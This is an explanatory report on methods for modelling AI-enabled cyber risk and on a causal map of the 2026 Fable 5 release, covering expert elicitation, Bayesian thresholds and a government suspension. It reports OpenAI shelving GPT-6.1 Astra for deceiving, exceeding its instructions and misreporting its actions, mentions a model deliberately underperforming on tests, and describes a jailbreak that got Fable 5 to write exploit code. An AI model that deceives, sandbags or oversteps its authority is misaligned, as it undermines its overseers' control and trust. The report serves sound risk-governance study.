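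In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated damage fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. The simulated experts reasoned, plausibly, that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. But part of the drop came from their uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower than the baseline's. If damage per attack has a minimum of $0.1 million, a most likely value of $1 million and a maximum of $10 million, the team's formula gives an average of (0.1 + 4 × 1 + 10)/6, or $2.35 million. An expert who keeps the same best guess but gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million lowers the average to $1 million, so the model could show a drop in risk that no expert had predicted.

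The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task. This is incoherent, because the question stated that the AI could solve all the easier tasks too. The human estimates of total risk rose steadily with difficulty, although one person's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline.

Even the description of the AI of 2025 is approximate. OpenAI's o3 had found five flaws in BountyBench, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st when the team ordered all 47 from easiest to hardest. These positions add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated o3 as an AI that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. In fact, o3 had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The systems are also out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview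 completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are realistic practice networks. The hypothetical AI is therefore probably a better guide to the present than the one the team called state of the art.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research institute GovAI, examines programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. When experts assumed the relevant AI capability was widely available, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold. They disagreed about which release policy would reduce the risk most.

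The SaferAI models would not settle that disagreement either, because they compare a world with AI to a world without it. A developer needs to compare releasing its model with withholding it while other models remain available. If damage would be $100 million without AI, $190 million with existing models and $200 million after the release, AI has doubled the risk but the release adds only about 5%. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and leave out defenders' responses, although a restricted release is meant to change both access and defence. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access, which would make the models much more useful for release decisions.

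### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has three steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, all three succeed in 12.5% of attempts (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they always succeed or fail together, the attack succeeds in 50% of attempts.

Real attacks usually fall somewhere between the two, often because a common cause affects several steps. Suppose half of all firms have weak security and each step succeeds 90% of the time against them, while the other half have strong security and each step succeeds 10% of the time. Each step then succeeds in half of all cases. But all three steps succeed in 72.9% of attacks on weak firms and 0.1% of attacks on strong ones, which averages 36.5%. Multiplying the three averages would give only 12.5%, underestimating the risk by almost two-thirds.

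Analysts can avoid this by estimating the chance of success at each step given success at the earlier ones. An attacker who has completed the first step is probably inside a weak firm, so the chance of completing the second is 82%. After two successes, the chance of completing the third is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct 36.5%. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before, so their multiplication is sound in principle. But the product will be too low if an expert overlooks the earlier successes and gives the success rate for a typical firm.

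Dependence has the opposite effect when an attacker has several ways in, as it did for the chance of at least one catastrophe in the Delphi study of AI risks. If the same unpatched firms are open to every route, three routes may help the attacker no more than the best one alone. Assuming independence can therefore make a model too optimistic when the attacker needs every step to succeed, and too pessimistic when any one route is enough.

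The four main factors also depend on one another, and the models mostly ignore this. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably try them. Suppose two cases are equally likely: AI is of little use, with 10 groups attacking and a 5% success rate, or it is very useful, with 40 groups and a 20% success rate. If each group makes one attempt, multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives 3.1 successes. The correct average is 4.25, because the high values occur together. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time preserves some of this dependence, since an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others.

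In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on LessWrong, a reader asked whether attacks would soar if they became very profitable, and whether defenders would then improve their defences. One of the modellers agreed and conceded that assuming independence was a limitation, but doubted that asking experts for the total risk would work better, because they might each have a different scenario in mind. This is a fair reason to break the problem down, but it doesn't correct the error introduced by multiplying the estimates as if they were independent.

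Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models assume independence. They consider this hard to justify because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating the dependencies takes work, as it does in a cross-impact matrix.

### A network with a threshold

A Bayesian network can represent a common cause directly, as a variable with arrows to everything it affects. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. They reviewed the limits that AI companies had set for themselves by 2025 and found most of them vague. Microsoft's limit, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers. Magic, a smaller developer, was more specific in including a tenfold fall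 in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure.

SaferAI's models follow one attack from beginning to end. Jackson and colleagues propose a network of the wider system, with variables for what the AI can do, how attackers behave and how well defenders respond. Its output is the probability of an outcome that matters to a regulator. If that probability passes an agreed limit, it triggers a specified action, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

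Their case study is phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages. A much smaller network than theirs shows the mechanics. One variable is whether the AI can run convincing phishing campaigns by itself, and the developer initially gives this a 30% chance. Another is whether most companies have strong email filters, with a 50% chance. Both point to a third, whether phishing losses exceed $1 billion in a year, which has this probability table:

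| The AI can run campaigns | Strong filters | Chance of losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 15% |
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 5% |

Averaging over the filters gives a 27.5% chance of large losses if the AI has the ability and 7.5% if it doesn't. Overall, the chance is 0.3 × 27.5% + 0.7 × 7.5%, or 13.5%. If the developer and the regulator have agreed on a limit of 15%, the developer may release the model.

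The developer then tests the model. The test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 20% of the time when it isn't. If the result is positive, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the AI has the ability:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

The chance of large losses rises to about 21%, which is over the limit. A negative result would have lowered it to 8.5%. The developer can also use the network to look for a remedy. If the developer made sure that companies had strong filters before the release, the chance would fall to about 12%. Delaying the release to improve the filters would therefore satisfy the limit without a permanent ban.

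The result can depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the developer had started with a 15% chance of the ability instead of 30%, a positive test would have raised the chance of large losses to only 16%, barely over the limit. People who want a particular decision could therefore argue for a starting probability that supports it, but an explicit number is easier to debate than a phrase like "meaningful uplift".

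The number of probabilities needed grows quickly as a variable gains parents. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no parents needs four, as in the table. With five parents it needs 2⁵, or 32, and with ten it needs 1,024. If the variable and its five parents can each be low, medium or high, there are 243 combinations of parent values, and each needs two probabilities (the third follows because they add up to one), making 486 in total. Experts would have to judge cases that no one has seen, such as a capable AI with weak filters, alert staff, few criminals and strict law enforcement.

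Modellers can estimate fewer probabilities by assuming that each cause can produce an effect on its own, independently of the others. The effect then fails to occur only when every cause that is present fails to produce it, so five causes require only five probabilities. Murray and colleagues use rules of this kind for alternative ways to complete a stage. But these rules bring back the assumption of independence, which was one of the problems the network was meant to solve.

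A probability limit may also be unsuitable for the worst outcomes. Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five fields combined probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They see little prospect of such guarantees for current AI systems, because developers train them instead of designing each part and can't fully explain how they work. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI that developers can prove is safe.

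### What 22 experts left unsettled

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of its authors, including Jackson, Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, had developed the methods under discussion, which makes the report's long list of their weaknesses more credible.

Researchers have found no consensus on which model structure suits which risk. Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other diagrams rest on different assumptions about how harm unfolds, so two teams that model the same attack with different diagrams may struggle to compare their results. A developer could also choose whichever structure gives the most convenient result, unless a regulator or standard specifies one in advance.

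Most of the models are also static. They describe one attack against one level of defence, whereas attackers change tactics when defenders adapt, sometimes within hours. Modellers can split a Bayesian network into time periods to include this feedback, but each new period adds variables and probabilities. They can also simulate many individual attackers and defenders who react to one another, or keep the model simple and replace it often. The participants worried that the field lacks the people and money to sustain either approach.

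Because any set of scenarios leaves out part of the danger, the participants thought that many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. If the estimated risk from nine scenarios adds up to $400 million a year, the developer has exceeded a limit of $300 million whatever the missing scenarios contain, but may or may not have exceeded a limit of $1 billion. The first conclusion no longer follows if the nine estimates are too high or if two scenarios count the same damage.

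The same harm could be counted twice because one attack can enable another. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, criminals steal passwords and sell them to other criminals. Most of the harm occurs when the buyers use the passwords, for instance to install ransomware. The team modelled the theft in detail and the later attack only roughly, and suggested linking the scenarios in future. The links would show how one scenario affects another, as a cross-impact matrix does for events.

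Wisakanto and colleagues try to improve coverage with their probabilistic risk assessment for AI, which Jackson and colleagues summarise. Assessors start from a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world and areas of impact. They trace possible harms forward from the system and backward from society. They then place each harm in a broad band of likelihood and severity, using a chain of three probabilities:

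P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(misuse | it exists) × P(harm | misuse)

With values of 80%, 10% and 5%, the result is 0.4%. Broad bands imply less precision than SaferAI's detailed chains, which seems appropriate where data are scarce. The systematic search is less likely to miss a type of harm, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### Testing a model before the disaster

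Catastrophic AI attacks have not happened, and the models are supposed to help prevent them, so nobody can check the models against past attacks the way insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. The workshop participants left this problem open but suggested several partial answers.

One approach is to build several models with different assumptions. If their results agree, the conclusion depends less on any one assumption. If they disagree, comparing the models can show which assumptions matter. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but both show that stronger filters would help more than an audit, which could be enough to choose between those measures. The participants pointed to weather forecasting, where averaging several models improves predictions. But weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, and AI risk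 models have no such record. The results of AI risk models may also agree because the models use the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

Sensitivity testing changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. In the small-firm ransomware model, raising the chance of running malicious code from the bottom of its range (20%) to the top (90%) multiplies the baseline by 4.5. Doing the same for collecting data, from 75% to 95%, multiplies it by only 1.27, so research on the first probability would be worth far more. But sensitivity tests vary only what is in the model, so they can't reveal a missing stage or an omitted defender response.

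Teams can also test parts of a model. Murray and colleagues checked whether their ransomware figures implied believable incomes for criminals, and found about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, this gave $600 million in ransoms, compared with $813 million in an outside estimate for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but half as many attacks with twice the success rate would have given the same total. In another test, the team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had deliberately falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert was paying attention, but the test involved only one person and three false numbers.

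Uplift studies provide stronger evidence. Participants attempt a task with or without help from an AI, and if the organisers assign the help at random, the difference between the groups measures its effect. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) is a recent example. Modellers could predict the success rates in such a study, then compare their predictions with the results. This would test the causal link from AI help to success at one stage of an attack. It would not show how many criminals would attempt the attack, or how much AI would help a hostile state's best hackers, whom the organisers cannot recruit.

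Data on real attacks could test larger parts of a model. The SaferAI team expects that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will make enough additional attacks for security companies to notice. This prediction is valuable because it could turn out to be false. A rise in attacks would be harder to interpret, since defences, law enforcement and the criminal market change while AI improves. Background figures also vary widely. According to a survey the team used, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and later fell by half in another. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* considers whether a 10% rise in cybercrime due to AI should count as severe, but a rise of that size would be undetectable amid fluctuations this large.

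Even an untested model is easier to maintain if its builders record the evidence for every assumption. The participants wanted teams to review a model on fixed dates and also whenever something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack. For a frontier release, the developer could list in advance the events that would make it reconsider the release decision.

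### What an expert's arrow rests on

In the SaferAI diagrams, an arrow runs from a benchmark score to the chance that an attack succeeds, but the score only indicates ability and does not cause attacks. If a developer trained its model on the benchmark's answers, the score and the estimated risk would rise, although the model might be no better at real attacks. If the model deliberately did badly in tests, the estimated risk would fall without any reduction in the real danger. The arrow is useful for prediction as long as nobody manipulates the score, but it does not show how manipulating the score would affect the real risk.

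Other arrows represent causal claims that experts dispute. The SaferAI team assumed that better AI could increase the number of ransomware gangs. In the discussion between the two rounds of estimates, some experts objected that the main obstacle to joining the trade isn't technical. For example, LockBit, a well-known ransomware group, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code and work alone, but critics replied that victims take a threat less seriously when it comes from an unknown gang. The number on the arrow is an average of the experts' estimates and doesn't resolve this dispute.

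Writing the arrow down lets a critic explain why it is wrong and recalculate the result without it. But the arrow becomes more credible only with outside evidence, such as a randomised uplift study or a well-documented case of gangs gaining access to better tools for reasons unrelated to the market.

Cyber misuse is the easiest case for this kind of modelling. It has an identifiable attacker, a publicly catalogued sequence of stages, and losses measurable in dollars. Many similar attacks happen every year, which provides a rough baseline, and researchers can test some of the stages in a laboratory. Murray and colleagues expect the method to apply to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI as well, but make no such claim for effects that spread gradually through society, such as labour market disruption.

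If companies use a new model to replace some of their analysts, there is no attacker to stop and no final stage at which the harm is complete. Some of the analysts find other jobs, lower costs may create new work, and employers and governments adjust over several years. The same change can hurt one group and help another, so people disagree even about what to count. The effects of a release on an election are also hard to model, because investigators can't rerun the election without the AI-written messages to see how people would have voted. In contrast, they can often establish that an attacker broke into a hospital.

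## A causal map of a frontier model release

### Forecasting the launch of GPT-4

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it tried to forecast how the launch would affect competition between developers. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company worried that a race could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner, which it called "acceleration risk". This concern was one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch.

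OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, its publicity or the way the model was sold would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It also noted that quiet publicity may achieve little when a new ability is easy to try.

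These questions were about interventions, so the answers are more useful for a release decision than the correlations in the 2022 survey. But OpenAI published only the direction of the predicted effects, so holding up the next rival model by a week or by five months would both count as reducing acceleration. Nobody can check the forecast about waiting because OpenAI went ahead with the release. The company itself called the approach experimental.

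In a separate analysis, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's international impact would most likely come through higher demand for competing products in other countries. It also identified many factors that could speed up a race, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and knowledge shared between scientists. OpenAI published these factors as a list, but they could serve as the first nodes of a causal map.

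### What Anthropic tested before June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the programme for defenders that Anthropic had started in April. At that time Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were strong enough to release such a model publicly. It changed its position in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

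Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Specialists reported what the model could do, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what the findings meant for the company's risk assessment. In one trial, ten chemists with doctorates worked on new chemical weapons, seven with the model and three with only the internet, and the model gave its users a significant advantage. In another exercise, pairs of biologists and AI specialists designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one.

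Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model could not yet replace the few experts who can develop new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as very low. It concluded that the cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, but possible, to break.

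The main safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that it had made the safeguards overly broad to release the model sooner. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on the models for 30 days so it could investigate attacks.

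Another classifier limited Fable 5's help with building competing models, which Anthropic feared would be equally dangerous but have weaker safeguards. At first, users got worse answers without being told why. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", as *Behold Mythos!* recounts. Anthropic quickly changed the safeguard so that users would know when it applied, and revised the system card two days after the release.

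### Three days on sale

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off every customer. The order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

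The order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other laboratories with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

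Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, but it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The law firm advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

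Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers had used it for three days before losing access for about 18 days.

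The episode also changed how Anthropic planned to handle later releases. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could obtain the technique.

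### The model that OpenAI shelved

By contrast, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its actions accurately.

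According to Jain, OpenAI based the decision on the model's behaviour in tests. A developer can make such a decision by comparing test results with a minimum standard, without forecasting how attackers, rivals or governments will respond, so a causal map would have added little. A map becomes more useful once a model has passed its tests and the developer has to decide who should get it.

Outside experts welcomed the decision but could not fully assess it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make these choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Baronchelli also warned that tests of a single AI agent cannot always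 predict how a group of agents will behave.

### Eight nodes and thirteen arrows

The following illustrative map of the Fable 5 release is based on public documents and later events, not on an expert panel. Another analyst could reasonably draw it differently. Its eight nodes are access level, safeguards, misuse, defensive use, jailbreak reports, government action, rival releases and public trust.

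In the table, evidence is experimental if someone changed the cause, or compared cases where it differed, and measured the result. It is observational if someone recorded what happened without controlling the cause. Expert opinion covers forecasts and informed arguments.

| Cause | Effect | Type of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access | More misuse | Expert opinion | Anthropic's threat assessments |
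| Wider access | More defensive use | Observational | Work by Glasswing partners |
| Wider access | More jailbreak reports | Expert opinion | Anthropic's expectation at launch |
| Wider access | Earlier rival releases | Expert opinion | The GPT-4 forecast |
| Stricter safeguards | Less misuse | Experimental | Cyber tests with and without safeguards |
| Stricter safeguards | Less defensive use | Observational | Harmless requests that classifiers flagged |
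| Hidden safeguards | Less public trust | Observational | The reaction to limits on AI research |
| Jailbreak reports | Government action | Observational | The June order |
| More misuse | Government action | Expert opinion | General expectation |
| Rival releases | More misuse | Experimental | Other models' results on the Amazon tasks |
| Government action | Narrower access | Observational | The suspension |
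| Government action | Stricter safeguards | Observational | The new classifier |
| Less public trust | More open safeguards | Observational | Anthropic's reversal |

The two arrows with experimental evidence both lead to misuse, and both experiments measured what models can do, not how many people would attempt an attack. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a difference between them in a cyber test must come from the safeguards. This makes the evidence unusually clean, but Anthropic ran its main comparison without anyone trying to evade the safeguards. The tests on the Amazon tasks show that attackers had substitutes for that use of Fable 5, but they don't show that attackers had substitutes for everything it could do.

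The evidence for the observational arrows also varies in strength. The order almost certainly caused the suspension, because Anthropic received it and shut off access the same day. The arrow from jailbreak reports to government action is less certain, because Anthropic inferred the connection from conversations with officials and from the timing. A single case also cannot show how officials would treat the next report.

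The arrow from access to rival releases is probably the weakest. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes this as an echo of the restricted Mythos release. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but its *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the stronger protections to Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step human guidance. A common cause could explain the similarity, as it could for the companies' programmes for vetted defenders.

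This arrow is well supported, but the burden on defenders could be much larger than Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions suggests, because that figure covers all users. If 2% of sessions involved defensive security work, the classifiers could have interfered with every one of them and still stayed under 5%. To estimate the arrow's strength, Anthropic would need the share of defenders' sessions that were affected.

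### Wide release, restricted release and delay

**Wide release.** Anthropic chose wide access with strict safeguards. On the map, wide access increases defensive use, but it also leads to jailbreak reports, then government action and finally narrower access. In June this loop affected defenders too. A jailbreak of the public version led to an order that also covered Mythos 5, so Glasswing partners lost the version Anthropic had reserved for them. The damage was limited because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, including Mythos Preview, which was nearly as capable.

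The safeguards were stricter after one pass through the loop. CyberScoop expected the new restrictions to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work. Government action therefore reduced defensive use first through the suspension and then through the classifier that helped end it.

**Restricted release.** If Anthropic had released only Mythos 5 to its partners, there would have been no public safeguards for Amazon's researchers to get around, and the route from jailbreak reports to government action would have mattered much less. But the government had other reasons to intervene. The White House had already opposed wider access to Mythos Preview in the spring, partly over computing capacity. A restricted release would also have excluded small software maintainers, who could use Fable 5 for ordinary programming even when it refused security work.

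Delaying the release would have let Anthropic make the classifiers more precise, which would have helped defenders without helping attackers. It is less clear that a delay would have prevented the suspension. Anthropic expected people to keep finding narrow jailbreaks whatever it did, and the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. An agreed severity scale might have made more difference than better classifiers, because it would have given officials a basis for treating the Amazon report as minor.

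Suppose a developer cares only about how many of the next 60 days customers can use its model. It can release now, or wait 14 days and lower the chance of an 18-day suspension. If p is the chance of a suspension with an immediate release and q is the chance after waiting, the expected days of access are:

release now: 60 − 18p

wait 14 days: 46 − 18q

Waiting is better only if p − q exceeds 14/18, or about 78 percentage points. A seven-day delay would have to lower the chance by about 39 points. This calculation leaves out misuse and the disruption to customers who depend on a model, both of which favour waiting. But it shows why people who agree on every arrow in the map still need numbers to decide whether to wait.

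A delay's effect on rivals is harder to predict. The GPT-4 forecasters expected a delay to reduce acceleration. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced a further pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down without waiting for Anthropic, but this does not refute the forecast, because OpenAI might have paused for longer if Anthropic had paused too.

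### The same release on a checklist

A short checklist for the same release could draw on what Anthropic had published by 12 June, before the order arrived:

| Question | Answer | Connection missing from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help attackers? | Yes, without safeguards | Other models can already do some of the same work |
| Are the safeguards strong? | Yes, but jailbreaks remain possible | Even a minor jailbreak could prompt an order that cuts off defenders |
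| Do the safeguards block harmless work? | Yes, sometimes | Pressure to stop jailbreaks could make this worse |
| Could the model speed up rivals? | Possibly, so a classifier limits it | Hiding the limit could damage trust |
| Do vetted defenders have access? | Yes, through Mythos 5 | A problem with Fable 5 could end that access |

Every answer is reasonable. The map mainly adds the connection between the second and fifth answers. A team that drew the map beforehand might have asked the government to treat Mythos 5 separately if a problem arose with Fable 5, or arranged for partners to switch back to Mythos Preview. The map also gives safeguards two opposite effects, so a team could not record "stricter safeguards" as a pure benefit.

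Anthropic's own assessment drew more causal connections than this checklist does. In the system card, Anthropic considered how general access could create new routes to harm, and it linked its release to the speed of other developers. But none of the card's nine chapters is about how governments or the public would react. Anthropic worked closely with officials for weeks and may have discussed those reactions privately.

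Both methods would probably have missed the most damaging detail, which was that an order limited to foreign nationals ended access for everyone because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign. Someone drawing the map could have included an arrow from government action to access and still assumed that the order would affect only foreigners. Both methods would also have missed Baronchelli's problem unless someone had thought to ask about groups of agents.

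A map may help a team discover a connection, but developers already know about the nationality problem, so a checklist is the better place for it. A question such as "Could we cut off one group of users at a day's notice?" takes minutes to answer, and a company can repeat it for every release so that nobody forgets the problem.

### Drawing the map in hindsight

The map fits the events of June well because many of its arrows are based on them. It includes a "Jailbreak reports" node because one such report preceded the suspension. In the matrix for the model that finds software flaws, government restriction instead follows widespread attacks. Most people assessing Fable 5 in advance would probably also have drawn an arrow from widespread attacks to restriction, but when the order arrived, Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm.

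An assessor who had thought of the right path might still have dismissed it as unlikely. Suppose that before the release a team gave an 80% chance that someone would soon report a jailbreak, a 30% chance that officials would then treat it as a national security problem, and a 20% chance that they would respond by ordering all access stopped. The whole path would have a 4.8% chance. A board could sensibly have released the model at those odds, and the suspension would not show that it had been wrong, even though a map drawn afterwards makes the path look like something the company should have expected.

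The later map also omits paths that seemed equally likely in early June but didn't happen, which is partly why it looks clear. A map drawn in early June might have had 30 nodes, including theft of the model's weights, a lawsuit, a shortage of computing power and a new law in Europe. Readers would have had no way to know that the path through jailbreak reports would matter most.

A fairer test would use a map that the developer dated and stored before the release, as in the experiment proposed earlier for comparing maps with checklists. That experiment needs several cases, and frequent releases would at least provide them.

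### Six weeks of elicitation

Releases in 2026 left little time for elaborate studies. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna about three weeks later. Astra's successor, GPT-6.1, was planned for October, four to eight weeks after Astra's launch. A Delphi study with three two-week rounds would take six weeks, plus the time needed to find experts.

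Making the judgements takes much less time. Eight nodes make 56 ordered pairs. If each node has two states, the thirteen arrows in the map imply 28 conditional probabilities for each time period (a Bayesian network would need at least two periods because the map has loops). At five minutes per pair and ten per probability, the judgements would take a little over nine hours. Most of the six weeks is spent recruiting people and waiting for their answers, so a developer could save much of that time by keeping a panel of experts on call.

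A developer also does not need a new map for every model, because the ways governments respond to jailbreak reports and defenders deploy patches change more slowly than a model's abilities. Anthropic already divides its risk assessment similarly, publishing broad risk reports at intervals and, for each major release, a system card describing what the new model changes. A team could build one map over six weeks and then spend a day or two revising the affected arrows before each release.

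A developer can first run the tests that might rule out a release, then consult the panel only about models that pass. If OpenAI had spent six weeks studying GPT-6.1's social consequences, for example, the work would have been wasted, because the model failed its alignment tests. Testing first does mean that the panel works late, when a launch date may already be fixed and the company is less willing to hear reasons to change it.

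No panel could have helped on the evening of 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the order immediately. The useful work for such an event is deciding beforehand who will contact affected customers, which older model defenders will use and what evidence officials will need. A team can make these decisions without knowing how likely a suspension is, so they are worth making even when there is no time to estimate a probability for every arrow.

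## Fit with risk-management standards and AI law

Jackson and colleagues observe that lawmakers increasingly call for assessments of catastrophic AI risk but largely leave the method undefined. A cross-impact matrix or causal network therefore helps a developer comply with standards and laws only where it produces something they require, such as a scenario, a probability or a reason for going ahead with a release.

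### The methods in ISO 31000 and IEC 31010

ISO 31000 describes the general process of risk assessment, and a companion standard, IEC 31010:2019, describes techniques for carrying it out, including causal mapping and cross-impact analysis. Koessler and Schuett follow IEC 31010's classification and place both techniques under risk analysis, the step between finding risks and deciding whether to accept them. Neither technique replaces the other two steps, because someone must supply the events before experts can link them, and a board must still decide whether a 12% chance of a wave of attacks is too high.

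ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Touzet and colleagues consider the standard less relevant to advanced AI than those that define risk by the probability and severity of harm, because ISO 31000 is mainly about risks to the organisation itself. A company that started from its own objectives might count an attack on a hospital only as damage to its reputation. But the broader definition also allows for benefits such as faster patching, which belong in a release decision and which a cross-impact matrix can include alongside the attacks.

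For their 2023 review, Koessler and Schuett started with IEC 31010 and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which gave them more than 100. They excluded techniques that cover only business risks, neglect rare extreme events or aim to make people reliable at routine tasks, along with many that deal with hardware failures. They then favoured techniques that handle interactions between events, combine different people's views and clarify future developments. They graded the ten that remained:

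| Step | Strongly recommended | Recommended | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Risk taxonomies | Scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams | |
| Analysis | Delphi | Causal mapping, bow tie diagrams | Cross-impact analysis, system-theoretic process analysis |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | | Checklists |

A fishbone diagram traces an unwanted event back to its causes. A bow tie diagram also shows the event's consequences and the safeguards on either side of the event. System-theoretic process analysis examines how interacting controls can fail. A risk matrix plots the likelihood of each risk against its severity and is unrelated to a cross-impact matrix.

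Causal mapping probably received a higher grade than cross-impact analysis because it is much easier. Koessler and Schuett call it relatively simple, whereas a cross-impact study can take up to several months. Checklists received the same grade as cross-impact analysis, so the review does not support replacing them with a matrix. Bayesian networks are not among the ten techniques reviewed.

Koessler and Schuett encourage companies to use cross-impact analysis before particularly important decisions, such as deploying a new model. They suggest starting with a few internal experts and existing software, asking for probabilities instead of scores, and bringing in outsiders if the exercise is useful. A company could list possible rival releases, funding rounds and new competitors, then estimate how its own release would change the likelihood of each.

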